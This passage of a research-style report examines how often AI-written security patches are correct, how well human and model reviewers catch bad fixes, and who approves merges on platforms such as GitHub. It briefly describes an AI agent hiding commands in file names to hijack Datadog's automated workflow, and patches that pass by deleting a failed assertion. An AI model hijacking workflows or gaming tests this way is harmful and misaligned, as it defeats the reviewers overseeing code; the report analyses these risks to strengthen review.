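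He also describes a flaw in the grading. The graders treated each project's official fix as correct, but the first official fix for Copy Fail contained an off-by-one error (it counted one too many or one too few). The kernel's maintainers corrected it in their next change. The researchers later found the same error in 129 of 400 ChatGPT patches and 119 of 383 Claude patches. The graders had caught it in 24 of those 248 patches.

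The Chrome flaw was a use-after-free, in which a program keeps using memory it has already released. About 40% of the patches that adopted the right overall design only moved this mistake into code that ran later, and the graders passed many of them as clean.

These known errors make the models look better than they were. If the graders had marked all 224 missed Copy Fail patches as clean, correcting them would lower the overall rate from 26% to about 22% and raise the share of patches with a new flaw from 4.5% to about 8%. Some of the other disagreements with human reviewers may make the models look worse than they were, because a grader that compares every patch with the official fix can reject a valid alternative. The 26% is therefore a rough figure.

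Ottenheimer goes much further and calls the study disinformation. That charge doesn't fit a paper that discloses both problems. But the disclosures are on pages 19 and 20, while the abstract gives the uncorrected figures, so his complaint that most readers would never learn of the problems is more justified.

*FLAWED’s Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research* (Hussain, 2026) criticizes FLAWED's scholarship. FLAWED claims there was "very little prior work" and lists 19 sources, mostly company blog posts. It omits AutoPatchBench, which Meta (2025) had published more than a year earlier. The omission does not change the results, but it probably made the study worse, because Meta's comparison with expert verdicts had already revealed the weakness later found in FLAWED's graders.

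### The Patch the Planet case and the interests involved

Mierczuk and colleagues added a case study of two patches from Patch the Planet, a programme in which Trail of Bits and OpenAI help open-source projects with AI-assisted security work. They argue that their tool would have warned defenders about the limits of AI-written patches in such a case. By Ottenheimer's account, the maintainers of one of the projects, the web server freenginx, declined the patch from Trail of Bits and shipped their own, which contained a bug that let a visitor crash the server.

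Two patches are too few to show how well the programme works, and the researchers picked their examples to make a point. Hussain adds that the paper mentions only engineers from Trail of Bits, though OpenAI had credited two other companies, Calif and HackerOne, with part of the work.

Everyone in this dispute has something at stake. 1Password sells security products and used the paper to launch its research unit, so a striking result was good publicity. Trail of Bits is OpenAI's partner in the programme that the paper criticises, and one of the two models in the study is OpenAI's. Hussain says all three of the paper's authors came to 1Password from Trail of Bits, where Hussain also used to work. These interests don't settle who is right, but outsiders can check either side's claims against the published patches.

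### How 26% and 86% fit together

Trail of Bits counted 2,634 of 3,067 patches (86%) that blocked the exploit supplied with the task. As Wheeler notes, Trail of Bits says in its review that this measure overstates how many patches were correct. The 86% is therefore an upper limit on the share of correct fixes in that set.

CyberScoop's article *More than half of AI-generated patches are broken* gives a third figure, a 47% success rate, apparently by combining the clean fixes with those that changed the program's behaviour. Each figure uses a stricter definition of success than the one above it.

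| What counts as success | Share | Patches counted |
|---|---|---|
| The supplied exploit no longer works | 86% | 3,067 |
| The flaw is gone and the patch adds no new one | 46% | 6,080 |
| The program's behaviour is also unchanged | 26% | 6,080 |
| The fix is also not fragile | about 17% | 6,080 |

If the 3,067 patches had the same mix of grades as the full set, about 800 would be clean and another 600 or so would have closed the flaw while changing something else. That would leave roughly 1,200 patches that stopped the exploit but, according to the graders, left another route open or created a new flaw. Such patches are common in other studies, so both results could be correct. The real mix in the smaller set may be better, because it is only about half the size of the full set and may contain fewer of the misleading prompts.

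A buyer who hears that a product "fixes 86% of vulnerabilities" should check which row of the table that figure comes from, as should anyone who quotes the 26%.

### PatchBench and more typical conditions

PatchBench is better evidence than FLAWED because it has 213 tasks instead of six, its prompts contain no deliberate errors, and it tests patches by running the programs rather than asking a model to judge them. In the table below, a task counts as solved only if the patch passed every check, not just the replay of the original attack. The researchers disclose funding from OpenAI.

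| Agent and model | Blocked the original attack | Solved the task |
|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 59.2% |
| OpenHands with GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1% | 58.2% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 56.8% |
| OpenHands with Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.0% | 47.9% |
| OpenHands with GPT-5 | 96.2% | 42.3% |
| OpenHands with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85.9% | 38.0% |

PatchBench and FLAWED both tested Claude Opus 4.8. In Claude Code, it solved 57% of PatchBench, about twice the rate of clean fixes across the two models in FLAWED. PatchBench gave its agents an accurate crash report and working build tools, while FLAWED required changes in several places and asked its graders to look for any mistaken change. Both sets of tasks are harder than everyday repair work.

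All 11 agents failed on the same 67 tasks, or 31% of the total. Shen and colleagues examined the 81 Codex patches that stopped the original attack but failed a later check, and found that 41 had only added a local guard near the crash. Agents also removed working features. In nDPI, a library that identifies network traffic, one agent stopped an overflow by deleting the whole block that extracted details of encrypted connections. New memory errors were comparatively rare, and over 95% of patches passed the check for such errors on harmless input. This agrees with FLAWED, which found that AI-written patches fail to fix flaws much more often than they introduce new ones.

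The benchmark's score is slightly too high. Shen and colleagues reviewed the Codex patches that had passed every check and found that 7.1% left part of the cause in place. Counting those as failures, the best agent's true success rate is about 55%.

PatchBench also examines whether models succeed by recalling the official fix. On an older benchmark of public flaws, 22% of Codex's patches were nearly identical to the developers' own, compared with 8% when the same model saw only the relevant code and could not explore the project. A close match doesn't prove memorization, because a simple flaw may have only one natural repair. PatchBench reduces the risk of memorization by moving each flaw into a newer version of the program and rewriting the surrounding code. Close matches almost disappeared after these changes. Scores from benchmarks that skip this step deserve some suspicion.

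### The AI Cyber Challenge and CodeMender

In the 2025 finals of the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, competing systems had to find and repair planted flaws without human help. Experts wrote the 63 flaws, 40 in C and 23 in Java. DARPA announced that the finalists together found 54 of them and patched 43.

The organisers' automatic checks accepted some patches that they shouldn't have. Shen and colleagues cite a later study of patches by the system Atlantis and by Claude Code that had passed all automatic validation. In that study, between 16% and 38% of the patches were wrong.

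In *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026*, Team Atlanta, which built Atlantis, reports that Claude Code running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet correctly fixed 33 of the same 63 flaws in the 2025 study. By early 2026, the best combination of agent and model fixed about 45. The share of submitted patches that were correct, which matters just as much to reviewers, rose from about 62% to about 80%.

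On PatchBench, the contest's three leading finalists, all specialised systems, did worse than ordinary coding agents with access to the same models. Atlantis solved 48.4% of the tasks, Buttercup 42.7% and RoboDuck 29.6%. Shen and colleagues attribute the gap partly to designs that compensated for earlier, weaker models. One component of Atlantis, for example, can change only one function per patch, which rules out many of the repairs that complex flaws need.

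Meta notes that Google's early work on repairing crashes with a language model had a fix rate of 15%. In October 2025, Google DeepMind announced that a newer agent, CodeMender, had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects over six months, and that researchers had reviewed each one before it was submitted. Without the number of patches the researchers rejected, this figure doesn't show what share of CodeMender's patches were correct.

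FLAWED and PatchBench both predate the models released since August 2026. PatchBench does include GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that CyberScoop noted were missing from FLAWED. In the same agent framework, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 58% of the tasks and GPT-5 solved 42%, so the newest models would probably do better still. Most of what has been published since August 2026 is about finding flaws rather than fixing them. In *Myths in R2Land*, pancake (2026) describes receiving 372 reports from OSS Scanner about radare2, a software-analysis program that one person maintains as a hobby, and finding no false positives among them. The accuracy of those reports is not evidence that the same model would fix the flaws correctly.

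### How often human fixes fail

The 26% and 59% figures mean little without a comparable figure for people. As Ottenheimer points out, FLAWED has no human baseline. It reports only an impression that developers would stand a good chance of noticing wrong guidance.

Older research gives some idea of how often human-written fixes are wrong. The earlier work found about 12% of security patches defective. In *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (2011), Yin, Yuan and colleagues examined fixes for bugs in released versions of four large operating systems and judged between 14.8% and 24.4% of their samples incorrect. Both studies date from before AI wrote a meaningful share of patches. Markovic (2026), in *Incomplete security patches show hackers where to look next*, reports that a growing share of fixes later turn out to be incomplete or open to a bypass. More recent figures would be difficult to use as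 a human baseline, however, because models wrote some of the fixes now in circulation.

So people seem to get between one in eight and one in four fixes wrong, and the models in these studies did much worse. The comparison is unfair to the models in at least two ways. A colleague had usually reviewed the human patches, whereas FLAWED and PatchBench graded the model's first submission. The human figures also include many easy bugs and miss any defect that nobody has noticed yet, whereas FLAWED checked every patch for defects and used six flaws chosen for their difficulty.

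Using the official fix as the answer key makes the problem worse, because the human developers then score 100% by definition. Ottenheimer points out that in the two projects where anyone checked, Linux and freenginx, the first human fix was faulty, and he gives the human success rate as "zero for two". That figure is no better than the one he criticizes, since both cases were noticed only because the fixes were faulty. The cases do show that experts can also fail to fix complex flaws correctly.

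*Are AI-Generated Fixes Secure?* (2025) compared patches for ordinary software problems and found that Llama 3.3 introduced nearly nine times as many new vulnerabilities as developers did. Llama 3.3 is far behind current models. A useful next experiment would give experienced developers the same six flaws, prompts and time limit, and have reviewers grade all the patches without knowing who wrote them.

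### Flaws that models fix reliably

According to Wheeler, models do best when the repair is confined to one line or a few neighbouring lines, especially when someone has told them what needs fixing. A typical example is adding a missing length check when only one piece of code copies the data.

Tim Jarrett of Veracode, a company that sells code-security testing, told CyberScoop that SQL injection is easy to patch automatically. The standard fix is to send the visitor's input to the database separately from the command, so the database never treats it as an instruction. Jarrett considers cross-site scripting harder to patch. In this flaw, a website displays one visitor's text in a way that makes another visitor's browser run it as code. The right fix depends on where in the page the text appears, and the same text may appear in several places, so a patch that works for one page may fail on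 another.

The type of flaw is only a rough guide to how hard it is to fix. A memory error may need one extra line, or its cause may be in a different part of the program from the crash, as it was in mruby. The failures in FLAWED were similar. Models blocked the route that the supplied test used but missed a neighbouring route with the same defect, or they repaired one file but overlooked related code elsewhere.

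Organisations can test how often AI-written fixes are correct on their own software instead of relying on other people's averages. 1Password suggests that they run its tool on vulnerabilities they have already fixed, then compare the results with the known fixes and the behaviour their developers expect. The comparison needs someone who knows the code, and preferably a check that the original fixes were correct.

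## Do reviewers catch bad fixes?

Many AI-written fixes pass a project's tests but are still wrong, so a reviewer is often the last person who could catch the error before release. Researchers know a fair amount about which patches reviewers prefer, but much less about how often reviewers reject bad ones.

### What reviewers prefer

Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026), in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, asked 111 master's students and 14 professionals to choose between two patches, one by GPT-4o and one by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for each of four real vulnerabilities in Java software. One of the vulnerabilities was nearly the same folder-name mistake as in plexus-utils. Every patch passed the tests, and the researchers had read each one to confirm that it fixed the flaw without changing how the program behaved.

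Participants rated both patches, chose one and explained why. Language models had written both, but the researchers then told participants that a human had written one and a model the other, and let them choose again. In half the cases, the researchers said the human had written the patch the participant chose, and in the other half, the one the participant rejected.

After removing responses from people who withheld consent or failed simple attention checks, the researchers had 93 left, 79 from students and 14 from professionals. Four ratings predicted which patch people chose. An extra point in a patch's favour, on a five-point scale, multiplied the odds of choosing it by:

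- 2.6 for preserving what the program already did;
- 2.5 for how well the participant understood the fix;
- 2.1 for removing the vulnerability;
- 1.9 for being ready to use without further changes.

Participants mentioned security in 45% of their explanations and ease of understanding in 36%. Among the professionals alone, 27% mentioned security and 43% ease of understanding. Iannone and colleagues suggest that the professionals took security for granted because they knew the patches had passed the tests. This is a guess, since there were only 14 professionals, but if it is right, experienced reviewers could pay less attention to security after seeing a clean test report.

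The false labels clearly affected students. Participants switched to the other patch in 32 of 186 cases (17.2%) when told that AI had written the patch they had chosen, compared with 12 of 186 (6.5%) when told that a human had. The whole difference came from students, who switched in 19.0% and 6.3% of cases, respectively. Professionals switched in 2 of 28 cases under each label, which is too little data to conclude that labels don't affect them. In nearly three-quarters of the second explanations, participants did not mention who had written the patches.

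The experiment measured preference and trust. It could not measure whether people detect wrong patches because it included none, as Iannone and colleagues acknowledge. Participants also had to pick one of the two patches and could not run the tests or look at the rest of the code. Both patches worked, so switching was neither a better nor a worse decision. But a statement that carried no information about the code changed some people's minds, and it could presumably do so when one patch is bad.

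### How many bad patches people detect

The most direct evidence on detection comes from a study of patches made by automated repair tools that predate today's AI agents. Papotti, Paramitha and Massacci (2024) showed 72 master's students patches for seven Java vulnerabilities. All the patches passed the available tests, but experts had sorted them in advance into correct, partially correct (the flaw is gone but the program behaves differently) and wrong.

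On average, the students identified 43% of the wrong patches as wrong and mistook 11% for correct ones. The detection rate therefore depends on what a reviewer does when in doubt. If the students had blocked every patch they could not confidently call correct, they would have stopped about 89% of the wrong patches. But they recognised only 24% of the correct patches as correct, so they would also have stopped about three-quarters of those. Most of the students had no experience of finding vulnerabilities, and professionals might be better at recognising both wrong and correct patches.

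Labels mattered here too, but in the opposite direction. When the researchers said that a patch came from a specialised security tool, more students adopted it, even when this was false. In the group given true information about the tools, students switched from a correct patch to a wrong one 17 times. They seem to have treated the tool as an authority.

Other experiments test whether reviewers notice flaws in ordinary code changes. In *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022), 150 people, most of them working software engineers, reviewed a 160-line Java change for registering users on a website. The researchers had planted two flaws. The program wrote the user's unencrypted password to a log file when a database error occurred, and it protected stored passwords with MD5, an old scrambling method that attackers can break quickly. Each reviewer received one of four sets of instructions.

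| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the logged password | Found the use of MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review the change | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| Look for security problems, with a 22-item checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| Look for security problems, with a 7-item checklist for this change | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

Asking reviewers to think about security greatly improved their detection of the planted flaws. Giving them a checklist as well brought no significant further improvement, even though both checklists contained items that pointed to those flaws. Many reviewers who received no special instructions said they had concentrated on other things, such as readability. Some thought security was somebody else's job, and one said they "would assume there would be some separate security assessment".

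People who review a security fix already know that security matters, so the lower three rows are more relevant to them. The reviewers in those rows still missed the logged password more than half the time. People reviewing a fix might do worse with a flaw that the fix introduces, because the original report draws their attention to the old one. Maintainers have the advantage of knowing their own code, whereas everyone in the experiment was new to the code they reviewed.

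Studies of real projects avoid an artificial setting, but it is hard to calculate a detection rate from them. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021) compared reviews in Google's Chromium OS project that had identified security defects with reviews that had missed them. Such a comparison can show which circumstances are associated with misses but not how common misses are, because the researchers select both groups and nobody can count undiscovered defects.

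### Over-reliance and fatigue

A reviewer who trusts an automated suggestion too much may stop looking for problems it doesn't cover. Early evidence of such trust came from people writing code. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) describes an experiment by Perry and colleagues in which developers with an AI assistant often trusted its suggestions too much and were more likely to write vulnerable code.

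*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) tested how an AI review affects human reviewers. In 72 reviews, 29 developers looked for quality problems planted in Python and Java programs, some starting from a ChatGPT review. Those who had one kept 89% of the issues it raised and mostly looked at the places it pointed to, but they found no more high-severity issues than developers working without it. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes what appears to be the same experiment and adds that the AI reviews turned up more minor issues but saved no time.

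That model is long out of date, and a current one would raise better issues. But the developers' habit of looking where the tool pointed could persist as tools improve, and might even get stronger. A security patch directs attention in a similar way, because it highlights the lines that changed but not those that should have been changed.

Fatigue from repeated approvals is harder to document. It's plausible that somebody who has just approved forty good patches will read the next one less carefully. But the experiments described here gave each person only a few tasks, and a decline of that kind would take far longer to appear. The available evidence is indirect:

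- In the experiment by Braz and colleagues, reviewers who took longer were more likely to find the logged password, and those with longer interruptions were less likely to. Neither effect was significant for MD5.
- Iannone and colleagues included eight simple attention questions, such as the name of a method that a patch had added. Of the 119 responses they had permission to use, 26 got at least five wrong. All 26 came from students, who were earning bonus points for their course.
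- Telemetry from more than 10,000 developers, which Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, cite, showed that the time spent reviewing each proposed change rose 91% in teams that used AI heavily.

In the telemetry, reviewers spend longer on each change, which does not suggest that they have started approving changes without reading them. The changes may be larger or harder to follow. More changes and longer reviews add up to a much bigger workload. *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) cites a group writing for the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, which argues that better AI contributions would not remove the burden, because a person still has to assess each one. If the time available for review stays fixed, reviewers will have to shorten reviews or review fewer changes, and the results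 for the logged password suggest that shorter reviews would miss more.

### Does judging a fix take as much understanding as writing one?

There is a good argument that reviewing a fix takes as much understanding as writing one, at least for complicated flaws. Whoever writes a fix has to work out what caused the flaw, which other routes lead to it and how the program should behave afterwards. A reviewer who doesn't know these things can confirm that the patch is tidy and the crash has stopped, but cannot tell whether the patch fixes the root cause or only the symptom. Wang and colleagues had expert raters work out each root cause before grading a patch. They consider such reviews usually reliable but far too laborious for today's backlogs.

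In the mruby patch, for example, the changed lines contained a sensible-looking check, and a reviewer could not have discovered the miscount elsewhere from those lines alone. To find it, the reviewer would have had to trace the bad value backwards through the program, which is most of the work of repairing the flaw. Someone who had done that could have written the correct fix with little extra effort. On this view, AI saves only the time spent typing a fix, so a team that doesn't have time to write a complex fix doesn't have time to review one properly either.

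A common argument is that checking a diagnosis is easier than making one. If the patch's author explains that the program miscounts arguments and names the line, the reviewer can go straight to it. Tests also help, because the reviewer can run them instead of working out the program's behaviour by hand. In the experiment by Iannone and colleagues, people favoured patches they understood, and the researchers recommend that repair tools explain how a patch prevents the vulnerability.

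This reply works much better for rejecting a fix than for accepting one. A reviewer who finds one input that still causes the crash can reject the patch without knowing anything else about the program. To accept the patch, the reviewer has to believe that no such input exists. This is consistent with the study by Papotti and colleagues, in which students identified wrong patches more easily than correct ones.

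A wrong explanation of a flaw can be as clear and persuasive as a right one, and a reviewer who starts from it may never consider another cause. Tests don't have this drawback. Iannone and colleagues used only good patches, so their results don't show whether a clear explanation would help reviewers spot a bad patch or make them more likely to accept it. The experiment with ChatGPT's reviews gives some reason to worry about the second. It is therefore most useful to give reviewers something they can run, such as a new test with an expected result, and a note of which routes to the flaw the patch's author checked. To judge whether the expected result is right, a reviewer needs to know what the program is for, which is often easier to learn than how every part of it works.

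### Can a second model replace the reviewer?

A model reviewer is cheap, does not tire and can run the program while it reads. In November 2026, Shen, Zhang and Wang tested how well model reviewers work by giving three Claude models 90 patches that AI agents had written for Django, a framework for building websites. All 90 passed the standard tests, but 55 were wrong by a stricter standard that combined stronger tests with a check of each label. The reviewers could see the problem description and the code, and could write and run their own tests, but they had no internet access and could not see the official fix.

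Each model reviewed every patch at three effort settings, which control how much work it does before answering.

| Reviewer | Wrong patches accepted, low effort | Medium effort | High effort | Correct patches rejected, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 47% | 45% | 2 of 35 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 60% | 49% | 3 of 35 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 64% | 51% | 4 of 35 |

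The strongest model, at its best setting, accepted 45% of the wrong patches, at an average cost of 12 cents a review. Higher effort settings helped all three models, but Opus improved very little between medium and high. If one in six incoming patches is wrong, as among Django patches that pass the standard tests, review by Opus at high effort would raise the share of correct patches from 83% of those submitted to 91% of those accepted. That is a useful improvement for the price, but nearly one in eleven accepted patches would still be wrong.

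The acceptance rates probably make the models look worse than they are. In a later classification by a model, the problem description clearly required the tested behaviour for only six of the wrong patches. Opus at high effort accepted one of those six. For another 32, the stricter test may have checked for behaviour nobody had asked for, so accepting the patch could be defensible. Across all settings, the reviewers accepted wrong patches 290 times. In 111 of those cases, their comments described the defect that made the patch wrong, but they judged that it didn't matter. A person who read the comments as well as the verdict could have disagreed.

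These were ordinary software changes, not security fixes, so the results may differ for vulnerabilities. The limited evidence on security is not encouraging. In an experiment by Trad and colleagues, cited by Shen, Zhang and Wang, a model averaged 55.4% accuracy when judging security patches designed to deceive it. Shen and Zhang work for Trust My Bot, whose software has an AI review every change, although their results give little support for relying on an AI reviewer.

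Model reviewers are not obviously worse than people at catching bad fixes. Students identified 43% of the wrong security patches in one experiment, and about half of the instructed reviewers found the logged password in another. The tasks differ too much to rank people and models. A stronger reason for caution about model reviewers is that they may miss the same problems as the model that wrote the patch.

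The clearest case is self-grading, where one model writes the fix and a fresh session of the same model reviews it. Shen, Zhang and Wang mention earlier evidence that models acting as judges tend to favour their own output. In FLAWED, adding a second grade from a rival model did not remove the problem, because both graders could make the same mistake. Running the same reviewer again doesn't help much either. When Opus reviewed 20 of the Django patches again at high effort, it reached the same verdict on all of them.

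Using a different model helps somewhat. Of the 55 wrong patches, Opus at medium effort accepted 26 and Haiku at high effort accepted 28. They both accepted 21 of the same patches, compared with about 13 if their mistakes had been unrelated. Haiku caught 49% of all the wrong patches, but only 5 of the 26 (19%) that Opus had missed. Whether a wrong patch was accepted depended far more on the patch than on the model. Models from different companies might share fewer mistakes, but they would still read the same ambiguous description and see the same passing tests.

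Memorization may be another shared weakness. Opus could reproduce many of Django's official fixes from the problem description alone. When its reasoning appeared to rely on a memorized fix, it accepted 71% of the wrong patches, compared with 46% otherwise. It may have approved patches because they resembled the memorized fix. Harder problems could also explain the gap, and a newly discovered flaw has no official fix to memorize.

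Bad fixes could also spread when the writing and reviewing agents work as a team. If a reviewing agent accepts a patch that merely deletes a failed assertion, other agents that see the verdict might treat the trick as acceptable and repeat it. It would be prudent to hide earlier verdicts from agents that don't need them.

A second model is therefore useful as an extra check, particularly when it supplies an input that breaks the patch. In the Django experiment, 216 of the 232 rejections included such an input, which a person can verify quickly. An acceptance deserves much less weight because it comes with no comparable evidence.

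### How the errors add up

Suppose that AI models write 200 security fixes and 25% of them, or 50, are bad. Tests catch 60% of the bad ones, leaving 20. If reviewers catch half of those, 10 bad fixes ship. If reviewers catch only 20% of the bad fixes that pass the tests, 16 ship. The inputs are illustrative, but the calculation works for any others:

bad fixes shipped = fixes × share bad × share of bad fixes the tests miss × share of the remainder that reviewers miss

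The last term is easy to get wrong because it covers only bad fixes that have already passed the tests, and reviewers may catch those much less often than they catch bad fixes in general.

Suppose that 30 of the 50 bad fixes have obvious faults and 20 have subtle ones. Reviewers would catch 70% of the obvious faults (21) and 20% of the subtle ones (4), so a manager who measured them on all 50 would correctly conclude that they catch half. But if the tests catch exactly the 30 obvious ones, the reviewers see only the other 20 and catch 4. The manager expects 10 bad fixes to ship, but 16 do, even though the measured catch rates for the tests and the reviewers were both accurate.

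A bad fix that passes the tests may be more likely than other bad fixes to get past the reviewer, so the two layers may not be independent. Both tests and reviewers catch a patch that fails in an ordinary case more easily than one that fails in a rare case. The test writer and the reviewer may also share a mistaken idea of what the program should do. Reviewers who know that the tests passed may look less carefully, as Iannone and colleagues suspected of the professionals they studied. Haiku's catch rate fell from 49% to 19% on the patches that Opus had missed, so those two checks tended to miss the same patches, although both were model reviewers.

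Checks can also complement each other. In the chat server, tests that used only short messages would pass the patch that silently cut long ones, but a reviewer who knew the documentation would reject it. A reviewer who concentrates on what the tests cannot cover could catch more than half of the bad fixes that get past them, and would add less by looking again for crashes.

Stricter reviewing can also block good fixes, which the calculation leaves out. Of the 200 fixes, 150 are good. If reviewers wrongly rejected good fixes as often as Opus did in the Django experiment, about nine would be lost or delayed. If they recognised correct patches only as often as the students did, most of the 150 would be lost or delayed.

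An organisation can estimate how often its own reviewers catch bad fixes. It could collect old fixes that passed the tests but later proved faulty, mix them with good ones, and ask reviewers who don't know the history to judge them. A few dozen patches would give only a rough rate, but it would apply to the bad fixes that reviewers have to catch because the tests miss them.

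## Who approves a fix before it enters the code?

Catching a bad fix helps only if someone can stop it from entering the code. On development platforms such as GitHub, whether anyone can do so depends largely on settings that each project chooses. One team may have a person read every fix, while another team using the same AI tool lets software accept fixes automatically.

### The approval point

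Developers usually keep the accepted version of a program on a main branch and prepare changes on separate branches. The author of a change submits it by opening a pull request, which is a proposal to merge one branch into another. The pull request shows the changed lines and collects comments, test results and approvals. Merging it adds the change to the accepted version, though users may not receive it until a later release.

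By default, anyone with write access to a GitHub project can change the main branch directly, without review. Branch protection rules can prevent this by requiring a pull request, a certain number of approvals, and a pass on automatic checks such as the project's tests or a code scanner. A project can also name code owners, who must approve any change to particular files. Authors cannot approve their own pull requests, so even a one-approval rule requires a second account.

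These rules let a team use a bot that proposes fixes but cannot merge them. The bot needs permission to create a branch, and on GitHub the same permission normally allows merging. The rule that a person must approve first stops the bot from merging fixes on its own. Alternatively, the bot can work on its own copy of the project, as outside contributors do, with no write access to the original.

An attack on the monitoring company Datadog shows the value of enforcing such limits in the platform. According to the tl;dr sec newsletter issue *Ramp's Security Agents, How Datadog Caught Malicious OSS Contributions, Obliterating Model Refusals*, an AI agent known as hackerbot-claw hid commands in file names and got one of Datadog's automated workflows to run them. But Datadog had blocked direct changes to main branches across the organisation and restricted what its workflows could do, so the attacker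 managed only to add a harmless change to an unprotected branch. These limits would also restrict a legitimate agent that had misunderstood its instructions.

Branch protection leaves some gaps. If an agent changes its patch after a reviewer has approved it, the approval may still count unless the project has configured the platform to discard approvals when a patch changes. This matters with agents that keep revising a patch until the tests pass. Also, if a developer asks an agent for a fix and then approves the result, the record may show two accounts even though only one person has looked at the code.

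### How automatic merging removes the person

GitHub's auto-merge setting merges a pull request as soon as it satisfies the branch's rules. If the rules require human approval, a person still has to approve the fix, and the setting only removes the need to merge it by hand. If the rules require only passing tests, no person takes part in the decision. Even with an approval rule, a project can leave people out of the decision by letting a second bot give the approval or by exempting the bot that proposed the fix.

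Dependency updates are a natural use for auto-merge. A dependency is outside code that a program relies on, and GitHub's Dependabot service opens pull requests that upgrade vulnerable dependencies to the nearest patched version. A short script can approve those updates and switch on auto-merge. It can limit this to updates that change only the last part of the version number, as from 4.2.1 to 4.2.2, which by convention means a compatible bug fix. The people who wrote the new version, and may have reviewed it, work on another project and don't know how this program uses their code.

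A model can also act as one of the automatic checks. Cursor, which makes AI coding software, has an agent that blocks pull requests with security problems. According to tl;dr sec, the agent ran on thousands of pull requests in two months and kept hundreds of problems out of production. OpenAI publishes a sample check in which its coding agent, Codex, reads a pull request but cannot change anything. Codex looks for mistakes in areas such as authentication and the handling of secrets, then writes a report. If it finds none, it is instructed to list the sensitive areas it reviewed and any gaps.

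Letting a model object to a fix is much safer than letting it approve one, because a mistaken objection wastes somebody's time but a mistaken approval can let a flaw into the code without anyone checking. The best model reviewer in the Django experiment accepted 45% of the wrong patches, so its approval shouldn't replace a person's.

### What current products allow

Anthropic sells a scanning service that drafts a patch for each confirmed finding and puts it on a branch for review. Anthropic's *Claude Security* promises that "Nothing ships without your approval". SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access to More Defenders* describes the same arrangement in August 2026, with any fix having to go through the coding agent Claude Code and get a person's approval before deployment. In the multi-stage verification that Anthropic advertises, Claude re-examines the findings to prove or disprove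 them, but does not check the patches.

Anthropic's *Claude Security is now in public beta* (2026) reports that several teams went from scan to applied patch in a single sitting, instead of after days of discussion between security and engineering staff. Much of that time was probably spent waiting, but the discussion also gave people who knew the code a chance to object. The product's promise of approval does not guarantee that a second person will have that chance.

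OpenAI's equivalent tries to reproduce each flaw in an isolated environment and then proposes a patch. It "does not automatically modify your code", according to OpenAI's help page *Codex Security*, as of the start of December 2026. A user can send the patch to GitHub as a pull request, according to OpenAI's *FAQ*. OpenAI advises customers to put these pull requests through their normal review and also to run its own AI code reviewer on them, which may catch some regressions. But Cloudflare recommends using one model to find flaws and an entirely different one to validate them, to avoid shared mistakes, and this advice seems just as good for patches.

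Codex Security belongs to Daybreak, OpenAI's wider security platform, which gained two products on 12 November 2026. Daybreak Red Team uses several agents to run penetration tests on web applications and can test whether a fix stops an attack. Daybreak Defense Factory runs scans and prepares fixes remotely, and OpenAI advertises that it goes from findings to fixes "at the push of a button". Developers can still examine, test and adjust the proposed fixes before integrating them, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersécurité : OpenAI enrichit Daybreak de deux outils d’IA pour traquer les failles* (2026).

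Copilot Autofix, one of GitHub's two routes to an AI-written fix, suggests repairs for problems that GitHub's code scanner finds. GitHub turned on these suggestions by default for customers of its paid security product (*Found means fixed*), but a developer still has to accept them. Since 7 April 2026, maintainers have been able to put several of these fixes into one commit, or saved set of changes, which GitHub (2026) presents as a way to reduce review time. Grouping fixes also makes it easier to approve them without considering each one, and harder to undo only the one that goes wrong.

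The second route also dates from April. GitHub's *Dependabot alerts are now assignable to AI agents for remediation* (2026) describes how a user can assign an alert to Copilot, Claude or Codex when a simple upgrade would break the program. The agent studies how the project uses the dependency, opens a draft pull request and tries to resolve any test failures. Nobody can merge the draft until someone marks it as ready. A user can also assign several agents to one alert and compare their drafts, though that leaves more code to read. GitHub warns that the agents can miss cases or introduce new problems and tells users always to review the result, but only a branch rule would enforce that review.

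CodeMender had the most human involvement when Google DeepMind described it in October 2025, because the lab's researchers reviewed every patch before a maintainer saw it.

| Arrangement | Who writes the fix | Who or what validates it | Who approves it | What can happen without a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Security | Claude | Claude checks the finding; the project's tests may check the patch | The customer | Scheduled scans, draft patches and new branches |
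| CodeMender, October 2025 | CodeMender | Automatic checks, then Google's researchers | The project's maintainers | Drafting and automatic checks |
| Codex Security and Daybreak Defense Factory | Codex | Codex reproduces the flaw and can test the fix | The customer, who turns the patch into a pull request | Scanning, validation and draft patches |
| Copilot Autofix | Copilot | The project's tests and code scanner | A developer, then whoever the branch rules require | Suggested changes |
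| Dependabot alert assigned to an agent | Copilot, Claude or Codex | The agent and the project's tests | Whoever the branch rules require | A draft pull request, once a person has assigned the alert |
| Dependabot with automatic merging | The dependency's developers; Dependabot changes the version number | The project's tests | Nobody, if the rules ask for no human approval | Everything, including the merge |

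The vendors can promise only that their own products will not merge a fix. If a customer's rules require only passing tests, a person may turn an AI-written patch into a pull request with one click, and auto-merge may add it to the code minutes later. That click may be the only human decision in the process, and the person can make it without reading the patch.

### How companies handle their own code

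Some companies give agents more freedom in internal code than their products give customers by default. *The defender's window is closing* describes OpenAI's internal programme, also named the Defense Factory, which grew out of an urgent security drive involving more than 250 people. Agents wrote all the patches and tested them against running services, checking both the flaw and normal behaviour.

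OpenAI first had people review the agents' work a few items at a time. As the results proved reliable, it automated the manual steps that kept recurring. It decided separately how much work agents could do and what they could change, so an agent can investigate many flaws without being allowed to merge anything. People still review "consequential changes", but OpenAI does not define the term, so outsiders can't tell how many fixes enter the code without human review.

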